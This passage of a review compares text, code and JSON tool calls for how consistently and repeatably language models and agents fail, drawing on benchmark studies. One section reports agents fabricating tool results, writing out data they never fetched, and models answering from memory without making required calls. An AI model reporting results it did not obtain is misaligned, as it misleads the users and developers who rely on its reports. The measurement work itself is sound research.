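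A habit like this could make failures very regular. A program that stops searching at 1,000 will miss every solution above 1,000 each time it runs. But the study did not test whether failures were more regular, because it analyzed reasoning only in solutions with correct final answers. This restriction was meant to separate the quality of the reasoning from success on the task. The increase in logical errors was therefore found only among right answers, and it doesn't show how often such errors lead to wrong ones.

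The judge's verdicts also warrant some caution. GPT-5 was one of the seven models under test, and a judge that looks for written steps may penalise a solution for leaving them to code. On average it preferred the solution without the interpreter in only 52.4% of pairs. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most in accuracy, it preferred the solutions with the interpreter. Two of the researchers also read the ten most suspect solutions from each model and found myopia in 54% of them. Because these were the worst cases, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary solutions.

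Even if code replaces arithmetic slips with errors of reasoning, the new errors could be random. A model may misread a question on one run in three and may get the same long multiplication wrong every time. To find out whether failures recur, researchers have to vary the problem or repeat it.

### The same problem with different numbers

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers in 1,121 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 268 harder problems from the MATH dataset, with about six variants of each problem. Correct programs for all variants of a problem would have the same structure, so a model that has found the general method should do equally well on all of them.

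The main measure is "all-variants accuracy", the fraction of variants the model gets right. Despite its name, it gives credit for each variant separately. The gap is the accuracy on the original problems minus all-variants accuracy.

Like ordinary accuracy, this average can't show whether failures cluster on particular problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025), a benchmark that makes the same kind of change to competition problems, includes consistency across variants in its score.

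Zhou and colleagues tested six models with several ways of prompting. These are some of the GSM8K results, with the gap in percentage points:

| Model | Form of answer | Originals right | Variants right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written reasoning | 91.9% | 72.5% | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Program | 88.9% | 75.7% | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Written reasoning | 93.7% | 69.0% | 24.7 |
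| Qwen-3-8B | Program | 70.0% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Written reasoning | 97.3% | 72.6% | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Program | 94.6% | 80.1% | 14.5 |

Programs narrowed the gap in all but two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-OSS-120B on MATH, the gap grew from 28.2 to 29.4 points. With Mistral-7B on MATH, the gap was smaller with programs than with written reasoning, but smaller still when the model answered without any reasoning.

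Gaps between the originals and the variants narrowed both because accuracy rose on some variants and because it fell on the originals. When the models switched from written reasoning to programs, accuracy on the originals fell in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the narrowing came from this fall and half from better results on the variants. Qwen-3-8B did worse on both, and its gap shrank because its accuracy fell more on the originals. Programs raised accuracy on the variants for five of the six models on GSM8K, but for only two on MATH.

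The original problems have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training with solutions written out in text. This could explain why models do particularly well on the originals when they reason in text. If so, part of the gap comes from familiarity with a particular wording and set of numbers, and writing programs may narrow the gap because that familiarity helps less with code.

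Most mistakes in programs that ran without an error message were of two kinds. Some programs skipped a step or got the logic wrong, and others mishandled rounding or a threshold. For example, a program may answer 3.4 when the question asks for the minimum whole number of books someone needs. A tester can describe in advance the kind of question that leads to rounding mistakes, as with the wholesaler's orders of exactly 100.00.

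### Training on programs

The same paper's second experiment provides the strongest evidence that code can make failures consistent. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on correct Python solutions to GSM8K problems. One version of the training kept the names and numbers in each problem, and the other replaced them with placeholders such as `alice_books`. The two versions gave almost identical results.

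A problem counts as a "new error" if the model gets the original right and at least one variant wrong, and as a "recovered error" if it gets the original wrong and at least one variant right. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B writing programs to solve GSM8K problems, before and after training with placeholders. The variant accuracy and the counts exclude mistakes that rounding would fix.

| | Before | After |
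|---|---|---|
| Originals right | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Variants right | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| New errors | 431 | 212 |
| Recovered errors | 167 | 87 |
| Original and every variant wrong | 20 | 48 |

The training made the model more accurate, which can be easy to miss because the paper emphasizes the gap. When the researchers counted rounding differences as errors, accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the variants, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 14.4 points to 13.7.

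Some of the fall in new and recovered errors therefore reflects fewer errors overall. We can correct for this by looking only at the originals that the model got wrong. Before training there were about 184, and the model got at least one variant right for roughly nine in ten of them. After training there were about 132, and it did so for about two thirds. The last row of the table shows the change more clearly, because the number of problems the model got wrong in every version more than doubled even though the number of wrong variants fell from about 1,600 to about 1,140. For Mistral-7B, the number of such problems also rose, from 158 to just over 200, as its overall accuracy improved.

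This is more direct evidence than a change in the kind of error, because it shows which problems the models fail on. Failures became rarer and more concentrated on particular problems, so they gained regularity in the sense used earlier. The experiment doesn't show how repeatable the failures are under random sampling, because the trained models always chose the most probable token and answered each variant only once.

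The researchers read through 20 consistent failures, problems that the model got wrong in every version, and found that it sometimes repeated a single mistake across all the variants and sometimes alternated among a few. Someone could therefore predict that the model would get such a problem wrong without knowing what its wrong answer would be.

It is also unclear whether code caused the change, because the experiment included no model trained on written solutions. Training of any kind may make a model commit to fewer approaches. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*. As they trained models to find a path through a network, without code, the models succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the share of problems they solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. The models began to fail every attempt at some problems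 they had previously solved on some attempts.

The same thing happened when Nguyen and colleagues trained models on GSM8K with half the problems solved in text and the other half in Python. The decline was small when every problem came with both kinds of solution. This suggests that the consistency may depend as much on the variety of the training examples as on whether they contain code.

The consistency in Llama and Mistral did not carry over to other settings. When the trained Llama answered GSM8K problems in text, its new errors fell only slightly, from 611 to about 585. On MATH, neither model became clearly more consistent. So a developer can't assume that a model's failures will be consistent on one kind of problem because they are consistent on another.

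Another difficulty is that about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have incorrect reference answers, by Zhou and colleagues' estimate. For GSM8K that is roughly 540 variants, compared with about 1,140 that the trained Llama appeared to get wrong. A model that solved these variants correctly would appear to fail on them consistently. The researchers say that removing the faulty items changed the gap only modestly. Incorrect reference answers are also less likely to affect the rise from 20 to 48, which requires a wrong answer to the original question as well. Still, both models are small and several years behind the best current ones, and the larger models in the study received no such training.

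### A newer model on easy problems

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) is a useful check because it compares text and code on a newer model without extra training. Kutakh used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. The model worked in three ways: in text, with a single program, and with a series of short programs, seeing each result before writing the next.

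Kutakh expected the single program to hold up best, because an interpreter handles changed numbers reliably. Text would come next. The series of programs would do worst, because a misreading in the first step would spread through all the later ones. The results did not follow this order:

| Method | Originals right | Changed problems right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
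| Text | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Series of programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Accuracy fell by 1.3 points in text, 1.7 with a single program and 1.4 with a series of programs. One version succeeded and the other failed in 23 pairs in text, 45 with a single program and 36 with a series. We would expect fewer such pairs with programs than in text if programs made failures recur more consistently on the same problems.

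The differences are too small to rule out chance (p = 0.096). The statistical test also assumed that the three groups were independent, although all the methods were tested on the same 1,000 pairs. Accuracy was 95% or higher throughout, so there were few failures to compare. The study doesn't support the idea that code alone makes failures more regular, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that training on programs can.

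Kutakh suggests that Haiku 4.5 does school arithmetic well enough in text that the interpreter helps little, while the interpreter will always execute an incorrect setup written in code. The paper cites earlier tests on the GSM-Plus dataset, in which code did slightly better than text when the numbers in a question were changed and worse when the question included irrelevant information. If that pattern holds, using code changes which kinds of question a tester should worry about.

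A calculator can also lower accuracy on easy problems. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added distracting details to GSM8K questions and compared written reasoning with structured calls to a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7% right with written reasoning and 76.6% with the calculator. When the model made its calls as usual but received useless results, accuracy fell to 48.8%. The calling procedure therefore lowered accuracy, and the calculator's real results made up only part of the loss. The model wrote no programs, so the experiment doesn't test code, but it shows that handing a calculation to a tool can introduce errors.

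The model failed very consistently on some problems in Kutakh's data. In one, a man answers two five-page letters a week from each of three pen pals and takes six minutes a page, which comes to three hours a week. With the series of programs, the model answered six hours on all eight runs of the original, apparently because it also counted the letters he received. It got the changed versions wrong only three times out of eight, so even this misreading depended on the details of the question.

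Another case shows how a faulty answer key can look like a systematic failure. A gardener is filling a bed 111 feet long with plants one foot wide, leaving gaps of 1.5 feet between them. She already owns 17 plants and buys the rest at 6 dollars each. All three methods consistently gave about 162 dollars, but the answer key says 342. If each plant and its gap take up 2.5 feet, 44 plants fit and she has to buy 27, which costs 162 dollars. Dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the plants' width, gives 342 dollars, and this suggests that the answer key is wrong. Kutakh treats the case mainly as a misunderstanding by the model, but allows that the problem itself may be at fault.

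### Asking the same question ten times

None of these comparisons measures repeatability at ordinary sampling settings, which requires asking the same question many times. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question, in text and through programs, from four models that are now old. They used five sets of problems and a temperature of 1.

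Entropy measures how much the answers varied. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 1 if they split evenly between two values, and about 3.3 if all ten differ. For the two OpenAI models, programs gave lower entropy than text in nine of ten comparisons. With text-davinci-003 on GSM8K, for example, entropy was 1.27 for text and 0.79 for programs. Results for the two LLaMA models were less clear, with programs giving lower entropy in six comparisons and higher entropy in four.

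*PAL* also reports that the standard deviation of total GSM8K scores across runs was 1.10 percentage points for text and 0.16 for programs. If each of the 1,319 test questions had an independent 72% chance of success, the score would typically vary by about 1.2 points. The 0.16 figure suggests that most questions gave the same result every time, though a total can also stay steady by luck over a few runs.

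Both measures include right and wrong answers, and programs were usually more accurate. Correct answers to a question all agree, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers even if its remaining mistakes are just as random. Cases where accuracy and entropy don't move in opposite directions can help show whether the mistakes themselves recur.

Two results for gpt-3.5-turbo point in opposite directions on whether programs make its wrong answers more consistent. On GSM8K, programs lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 82.4%, and entropy fell from 0.57 to 0.49. Since accuracy did not rise, the wrong answers were probably repeating more often. On a version of GSM8K with very large numbers, programs raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.9%, but entropy also rose, from 1.65 to 2.43, so the wrong answers seem to have become more scattered.

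## Experiments on tool use: code against JSON calls

In the mathematics experiments, a program took its numbers from the question and only had to compute. An agent's program also fetches data and makes changes through tools, so it can go wrong in new ways, such as leaving out a call or misreading what a tool returns. The alternative to code also differs, because with JSON calls the model already writes structured output and ordinary software carries out each call.

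### Chains and batches

Some tasks need a chain of tool calls, each using the previous result. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the distance between two places. The agent looks up the coordinates of both places, then passes them to a tool that calculates the distance. With JSON calls, the model has to copy the coordinates into the next request. It may copy a number wrongly, but it can also notice if the lookup returned the wrong town. In a script, a variable carries the coordinates, which prevents copying errors, but the model has to write the whole chain before it sees any result.

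Other tasks need many independent calls, such as fetching 100 of the wholesaler's orders. With JSON calls, the model can request them all in one response but has to write out each call, while a script can make them all in a loop.

| | JSON calls | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The model miscopies a value or stops early, or long results fill its context | The script misreads a tool's result, or crashes after some actions have already taken effect |
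| Batch | The model leaves out a record or gets one argument wrong | A syntax error prevents every call, or a mistake in the loop affects every call |

Du and colleagues largely agree with OpenAI on when to use scripts, and add that a result should go back to the model if it might change the plan or has an unfamiliar format. OpenAI's interface lets developers enforce such a division by limiting a tool to direct calls or to scripts. Developers can also allow both, and an approval rule can pause a running script.

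### Fourteen models on one benchmark

The comparison by Patel and colleagues covers the most models. They tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, at temperature 0 on 309 tasks from the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. In one task, the model has to find a circle's circumference from its radius and a square's area from its side. To pass, it must make both calls with the right arguments. A script that crashes scores zero, and the model can't rewrite it.

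Scripts matched or beat JSON calls in 11 of the 14 models, but their average was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) account for the lower average. Without them, scripts average 82.3% and JSON calls 78.0%. The table shows those three models and three others, with results from a separate test on 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls.

| Model | Main test, JSON | Main test, script | Chains, JSON | Chains, script |
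|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |

On chains of tool calls, scripts did better than JSON calls in only six models, tied in one and did worse in seven, even though scripts should have an advantage because a JSON agent needs another round of sampling for each call. Patel and colleagues report that scripts led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, though only ten of the chains had more than 12.

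### Scripts without line breaks

The three OpenAI models lost points in the main test because they wrote a backslash followed by the letter n, the usual code for a line break, where the script needed an actual line break. This causes a syntax error, which stops the script before it makes any call. One-line scripts still worked because they have no line breaks. On the chains, GPT-4.1 completed 51 of 52 with JSON calls and only 21 with scripts.

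The prompt explicitly asked for real line breaks, and GPT-5-nano, a smaller and earlier model than GPT-5.4-mini, followed that instruction. Patel and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a gap in the models' abilities rather than a fault in the prompt.

The rule "multi-line scripts crash" doesn't predict the results very well, even though this looks like a systematic failure with one cause and a simple description. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini completed more than 80% of the chains with scripts, although chains generally need several lines. Both also made every required call in a test of large batches. The printed examples for those two tests pass the script to a Python tool, while the main test's prompt specifies a shell command, so the way the script is wrapped may matter.

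In another test that supports the same conclusion, Patel and colleagues added descriptions of irrelevant functions until the model had 128 to choose from. With scripts, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 45.2% to 80.6% and GPT-4o's from 51.6% to 74.2%. Patel and colleagues think the extra descriptions helped models find the right function. The longer prompt may also have led the models to write line breaks correctly more often, and the scores don't distinguish between the two explanations. Each condition had only 31 tasks.

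So a developer can easily recognize this failure after a crash but may struggle to predict which requests will cause one. A syntax check always catches the faulty script before it runs, and an agent that receives the error message can try again, though the experiment did not allow retries.

### Missing calls in large batches

JSON calls had a systematic failure of their own. Patel and colleagues tested batches of 7 to 48 calls, and ten of the models made every call with either interface. But GPT-5's results with JSON calls worsened in batches of more than 13, and it completed 71.9% of the batches, compared with 96.9% with scripts.

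Claude Sonnet 5 then received larger batches. With JSON calls, it made every call in all batches of up to 70 calls, but in only 75% of batches of 72 and in none of the batches of 100. With scripts, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6-Sol had no trouble with 100 JSON calls, so the limit seems to come from how particular models write out long lists of calls.

A developer can foresee this failure more easily than the line-break failure, because the number of calls is often known in advance. But it is harder to notice when it happens. If the wholesaler's agent fetches only 93 of 100 orders, all 93 results look normal and the day's sales total is too low. Software can catch this by comparing the number of results with the number of orders, but somebody has to add that check.

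Both interfaces produce failures that people can describe, and which one a developer sees depends on the model. Patel and colleagues emphasize the model's generation. This fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do badly with scripts, and the GPT-5.6 models, which do well, but it is only a rough guide. GPT-5.4-mini has the line-break problem, while GPT-5, released seven months earlier, does not. Claude Sonnet 5, another exception, is one of the newest models in the study. A developer who changes models therefore has to test for both failures again.

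### Answers without running the tools

Some of the batch tasks required an overall answer, such as which three countries have the largest populations. Patel and colleagues found that models often gave the right answer from memory without looking up every country. The researchers scored these answers as correct, so they separately recorded whether the model had made all the calls. An answer from memory is right only while the tool's data match what the model learned in training. One task avoids this problem by using invented countries, such as Zorbania and Keltross.

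An agent can't know today's orders from its training, so any orders it reports without looking them up are made up. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined this kind of fabrication in 13 models. Among runs with wrong results, the share that included a fabricated tool result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of this came from the software around the models. The models wrote their actions as text, and the software looked for a line marked as an action or as a final answer. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 wrong runs without a tool call, a single response contained both. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run, so the tool never ran and the answer contained the result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native function calling.

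This failure is very regular, but it is unrelated to whether the agent uses code. A fixed rule in the surrounding program caused a recurring behavior of the models to fail in the same way hundreds of times.

### Tools that return real data

The tools in Patel and colleagues' study only return the arguments they receive. In one chain, the agent must find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The circumference tool returns only the radius, so the script calculates the circumference itself and passes that to the next tool. The experiment therefore tests whether models write correct calls, but not whether their scripts can use what a real tool returns.

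The smaller tests have 31 to 52 tasks each, so results for individual models are uncertain. Every model tried each task once, so the study shows which kinds of task the models fail but not whether a given failure would recur. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, also describe the results more favorably than their tables justify. They write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code as with JSON calls in all three smaller tests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% on chains with JSON calls and 73.1% with code.

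Scripts have a weakness that shows up when they call working tools. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) built a simulated company with 42 tools, for functions such as billing, inventory and chat, that return data and change records. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks at temperature 0, and a program checked the company's records afterwards. Rai tested scripts with and without a short description of what each tool returns, such as field names.

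| Model | JSON calls | Scripts, results described | Scripts, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

For Gemma and Nemotron, these descriptions determined whether scripts did better or worse than JSON calls. A model making JSON calls sees each result before it writes the next call, but a model writing a script has to guess the format of the results unless somebody describes it. The agents could run up to three scripts per task, which gave them some chance to correct a bad guess but did not make up for the missing descriptions.

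The success rates don't show how the scripts failed, but the wholesaler's script illustrates two possibilities. Suppose a tool returns each order's value in a field called `amount`, and the model guesses `total`. If the script reads `order["total"]`, it crashes on the first order. If it reads `order.get("total", 0)`, which substitutes 0 for a missing field, it invoices every customer for 0 euros without an error message. In both cases, the wrong guess affects the whole batch. A line of documentation might have prevented the wrong guess, and OpenAI advises developers to declare the structure of a tool's results for this reason.

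Rai's main comparison isn't perfectly even, because the JSON agents received descriptions of all the tools while the script agents searched for the ones they needed. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted in Qwen's context, and it failed all ten tasks with JSON calls, compared with one in ten with scripts. When a small model preselected the tools for both kinds of agent, scripts still did better with all three models (98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen). However, the script agents in that test could fall back on JSON calls. Rai also wrote the descriptions of results by hand and adjusted them on practice tasks, so ordinary documentation might help less.

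### Coding agents restricted to code

If the interface determines which tasks fail, taking away every tool except the one that runs code should change which tasks an agent fails. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested this with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three sets of tools: its normal tools, a command line with tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs code. The researchers ran 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to real software three times with each set.

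Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between code alone and the cheaper of the other two tool sets, but costs differed more. Code alone was 24.6% cheaper for Claude on the computing tasks and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on the repairs. It was 14.4% more expensive for Claude on the repairs, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cost came from tasks where at least one tool set usually failed.

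The nine runs of each task give some evidence on repeatability. For Claude, all nine had the same outcome on 90.3% of the computing tasks and 74% of the repairs; for Codex, the figures were 94.6% and 79%. The published counts also imply that Claude failed 42 of the 100 repairs, and Codex 49, in at least two of the three runs with every set of tools. Most failures on the repairs therefore recurred whichever tools the agent had, and the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the interface.

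The agents may still have made different mistakes each time, because a repair can fail the hidden tests in many ways. The study is also only indirect evidence on how JSON calls compare with code, since agents could run code in all three conditions. Only an instruction in its prompt restricted Codex, although it used the forbidden editing tool in very few cases.

### Comparisons with repeated runs

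No published study appears to have run the same tool tasks many times with both JSON calls and scripts and recorded whether each failure recurred. A few have repeated tasks, but they report averages or repeated successes.

*CaveAgent* (2026) compared JSON calls with Python on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, with three runs per setting. Python had the higher average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and business. *E-Bench* (2026) gave 11 models a tool for running code in addition to their usual tools, and average success over three runs rose for all of them. But the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than 70% of tasks, and the weakest did so on 21%. These percentages don't distinguish tasks that failed once from tasks that failed every time.

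Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, which reports ten runs of each of 65 software repair tasks. They compared a plain command line, a command line with added tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and an interface that accepted only Python code. The table shows the estimated chance that nine runs of the same task would all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

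| Model | Command line | With structured tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

Structured tools helped all three models, and the advantage held when Xu and colleagues ran the tasks 30 times with Qwen and Kimi. Qwen gained most, probably because it makes many small mistakes on the command line. With structured tools, edits that broke a file fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01, but attempts to use a wrong file or target rose from 0.52 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stricter tools were reporting mistakes that the command line would have let through.

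Average success was similar with all the interfaces. If the averages are equal, a higher chance of nine successes in a row suggests that successes are concentrated on certain tasks and failures on others. By that reasoning, structured tools made outcomes more repeatable, while Python made them slightly less repeatable for Qwen and Kimi and made no difference for Claude. The evidence is indirect, because small differences in average success could produce the same pattern. But it fits the theory, since the Python agents wrote new code in every run, so no saved program could repeat a fault across runs.

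## Repeated runs: how often the same task gets a different result

Testing whether a failure is repeatable requires running the same task again. For an agent that uses code, a rerun can mean three things, each of which leaves a different amount to chance.

| What somebody repeats | Example | What can change between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Running a saved program | The same script receives the same order twice | The data that tools return and the software the script relies on |
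| Writing a program | The model receives the same discount rule twice and writes two scripts | The script, and with it the orders that fail |
| A whole agent session | The agent starts over with the same day's orders | Every script, tool call and decision, and the timing of servers and networks |

Most studies with many runs repeat whole sessions or ordinary text answers. Only the first study below compares a saved program with direct answering.

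### Writing a program once and reusing it

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a model writes a program once and the program then runs without the model. A person describes a workflow in a structured file, and the model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into a ready-made template. The system then looks for security flaws in the function, checks its syntax, runs it on test cases and compares its outputs with known correct ones. If the function fails any of these checks, the system returns the error to the model, which writes another version.

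The experiment used 400 tasks from a version of the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0. When inputs were repeated, the saved programs always gave the same output, while the model handling each request directly did so 95% of the time. The first result is almost guaranteed, but the second is more informative because it measures the variation that remains at temperature 0. Both figures count matching outputs, which can still be wrong. The experiment also didn't test having the model write a new program for each request, as many agents do.

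The system produced correct programs for 384 of the 400 tasks. For the other 16, its programs passed the syntax and execution checks but failed the last check because they returned wrong values. In use, these programs would have given wrong results without an error message.

Trooskens and colleagues report that every program that passed the checks worked reliably. This is partly circular, because the last check kept only programs that matched the known answers. In ordinary use, a script that passes a few test orders may still be wrong on others. The researchers also call their result for the checks a "simulated ablation", which suggests that they simulated the effect of removing a check rather than deploying unchecked programs. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

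### Fixed programs that call a model

Saved programs did much worse when the task required understanding language. Trooskens and colleagues also ran a test that involved extracting key fields, such as the date and total, and individual line items from 5,680 invoices. The invoices came from hundreds of vendors and had varied layouts and errors in the scanned text.

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right |
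|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without a model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Fixed program that calls a model to read each field | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% |

The fixed rules were regular expressions, which search for set patterns of characters and so make the same mistakes on every run. They found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of amounts.

Adding the model restored the accuracy but also brought back some randomness. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that the results of these model calls vary as the model does, but they don't report how often an extracted field changed between runs. Their system checks that each value has the right format, which doesn't catch a plausible wrong value.

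In one of their examples, a small variation can change whether an insurer's program approves payment for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in four values, including body mass index (BMI). The program approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the BMI is at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed.

Suppose a patient without diabetes has tried another treatment, and the notes give a BMI of 29.4 last year and 30.2 now. If the model picks different figures on different runs, the decision changes even though the rule is fixed. Both figures pass the workflow's check that BMI is between 10 and 100. But someone investigating a refusal can see that the BMI caused it and look up that one value in the notes.

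*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An expert writes the program that controls the order of steps, or edits a model's draft of it, and a model handles only certain steps. The researchers tested this system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which trip plans must meet budgets and other rules. It produced acceptable plans for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, which uses several cooperating agents and ran on the same model.

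The number of broken rules fell from 275 to 11. One rule is that a plan can't include the same restaurant twice. ATLAS gives its agents such rules in a prompt, which a model may or may not follow on a given run. The fixed program rejects any plan that repeats a restaurant. It makes an occasional failure impossible, but only for rules that somebody has written into it.

The two counts may not be directly comparable, because the 275 violations come from 1,000 requests, while a success rate of 35.56% would be consistent with 64 successes in 180. The figures measure correctness, not how often the same request would get the same plan.

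### Repeating whole coding sessions

When an agent writes its code again from scratch, the result can change even at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) provides a measurement of this, although it mainly tests a way of giving feedback to coding agents. Its system examines a web application after the agent's first attempt fails, then sends the agent its findings. Because the feedback for a task arrives only after the first attempt, the researchers could compare first attempts in a run with feedback and a run without it.

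The experiment used 50 web projects, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. With the model MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across repeated runs. With another model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 (12.7%) changed.

These percentages look small mainly because most tasks failed both times. MiniMax M2.7 passed about 18% of tasks on the first attempt in one run and 16% in the other. These rates and the 113 changed results imply that about 230 tasks passed at least once, and only about half of those passed in both runs. A developer who saw this agent complete a task therefore couldn't be confident that it would do so again.

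Not all of these changes are due to chance. An agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project, and the skipped tasks count as failures, so one early difference can affect many results. Feedback in one of the runs may also have helped the agent get past a task that stopped it in the other. Projects that received no feedback in either run are easier to compare. In one of these, which used the web framework Next.js, success within two attempts fell from 50% to 0%, although the rule about skipped tasks still exaggerates such swings.

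Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to the agent's environment rather than to sampling. In their logs, servers took longer to start in one run than in another, some commands exceeded a 60-second limit, and files appeared in a different order. They don't measure how much each cause contributed.

Some of these problems would also affect a saved script, which may fail if a database is slow to respond. But the script will handle the delay the same way each time, by retrying or by stopping with an error. An agent that sees the error may retry in one run and rewrite its script in another, so a delay of a few seconds can lead to a different program that fails on different inputs.

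### Longer runs and less consistent errors

An agent can fail the same task twice in different ways, which a count of passes and fails can miss. Hägele and colleagues measured this variation with error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from differences between runs. They used questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. They collected at least 30 samples per question unless otherwise noted. For the repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, so two failed repairs with different faults could count as different results.

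The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that is random, was higher on questions where the model's reasoning was longer on average and on repairs that took more actions.

Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, even though models reason for longer on harder questions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much less consistent, although its accuracy was similar.

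But this doesn't prove that the extra length causes the inconsistency. An attempt may become long because the model took an unusual approach. When the researchers used the models' settings to increase the amount of reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy.

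In Hägele and colleagues' study, software agents wrote code and still became less consistent as they took more actions, so writing code doesn't prevent this. The study did not compare code with text. A script might help if it replaces many separate decisions with one loop, but nobody has tested this with repeated runs.

One of the paper's smaller experiments comes closer to comparing text with code. Models were trained to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to make a function as small as possible. They generated each adjustment as a string of digits, and random variation made up a growing share of their error as the steps accumulated. Larger models got closer to the right answer, but their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones. The optimizer itself, run as code, follows the same path whenever it starts from the same numbers. The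 experiment used small, specially trained models, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it is in a commercial agent.

### Thirty runs of the same benchmark

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of system and benchmark 30 times. It tested ten methods of prompting one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared 12 models using a single simple prompt. The six benchmarks included HumanEval, in which models write short Python functions, but most required text answers.

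On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best prompting method beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each method once could easily have chosen the weaker one.

The researchers also divided the differences in scores by source. About three quarters came from identifiable factors, such as the benchmark, the question, the system, and which questions were hard for a particular system. Only about 1% came from some runs scoring higher overall than others. The remaining quarter had no identified source. It includes cases where the same system answered the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

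Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised average scores but left the spread almost unchanged. Potamitis and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation may come from the providers' computing systems or from random choices within the prompting methods.

In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Three of the methods explored partial solutions and relied on an imperfect judgment of which ones were promising. When the researchers replaced this judgment with an exact evaluation, average scores rose and results varied less between runs for all three methods. The experiment didn't compare answers in text and code, but it suggests that calculating one uncertain step exactly can make a whole process more repeatable.

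### Agents that become more accurate but not more consistent

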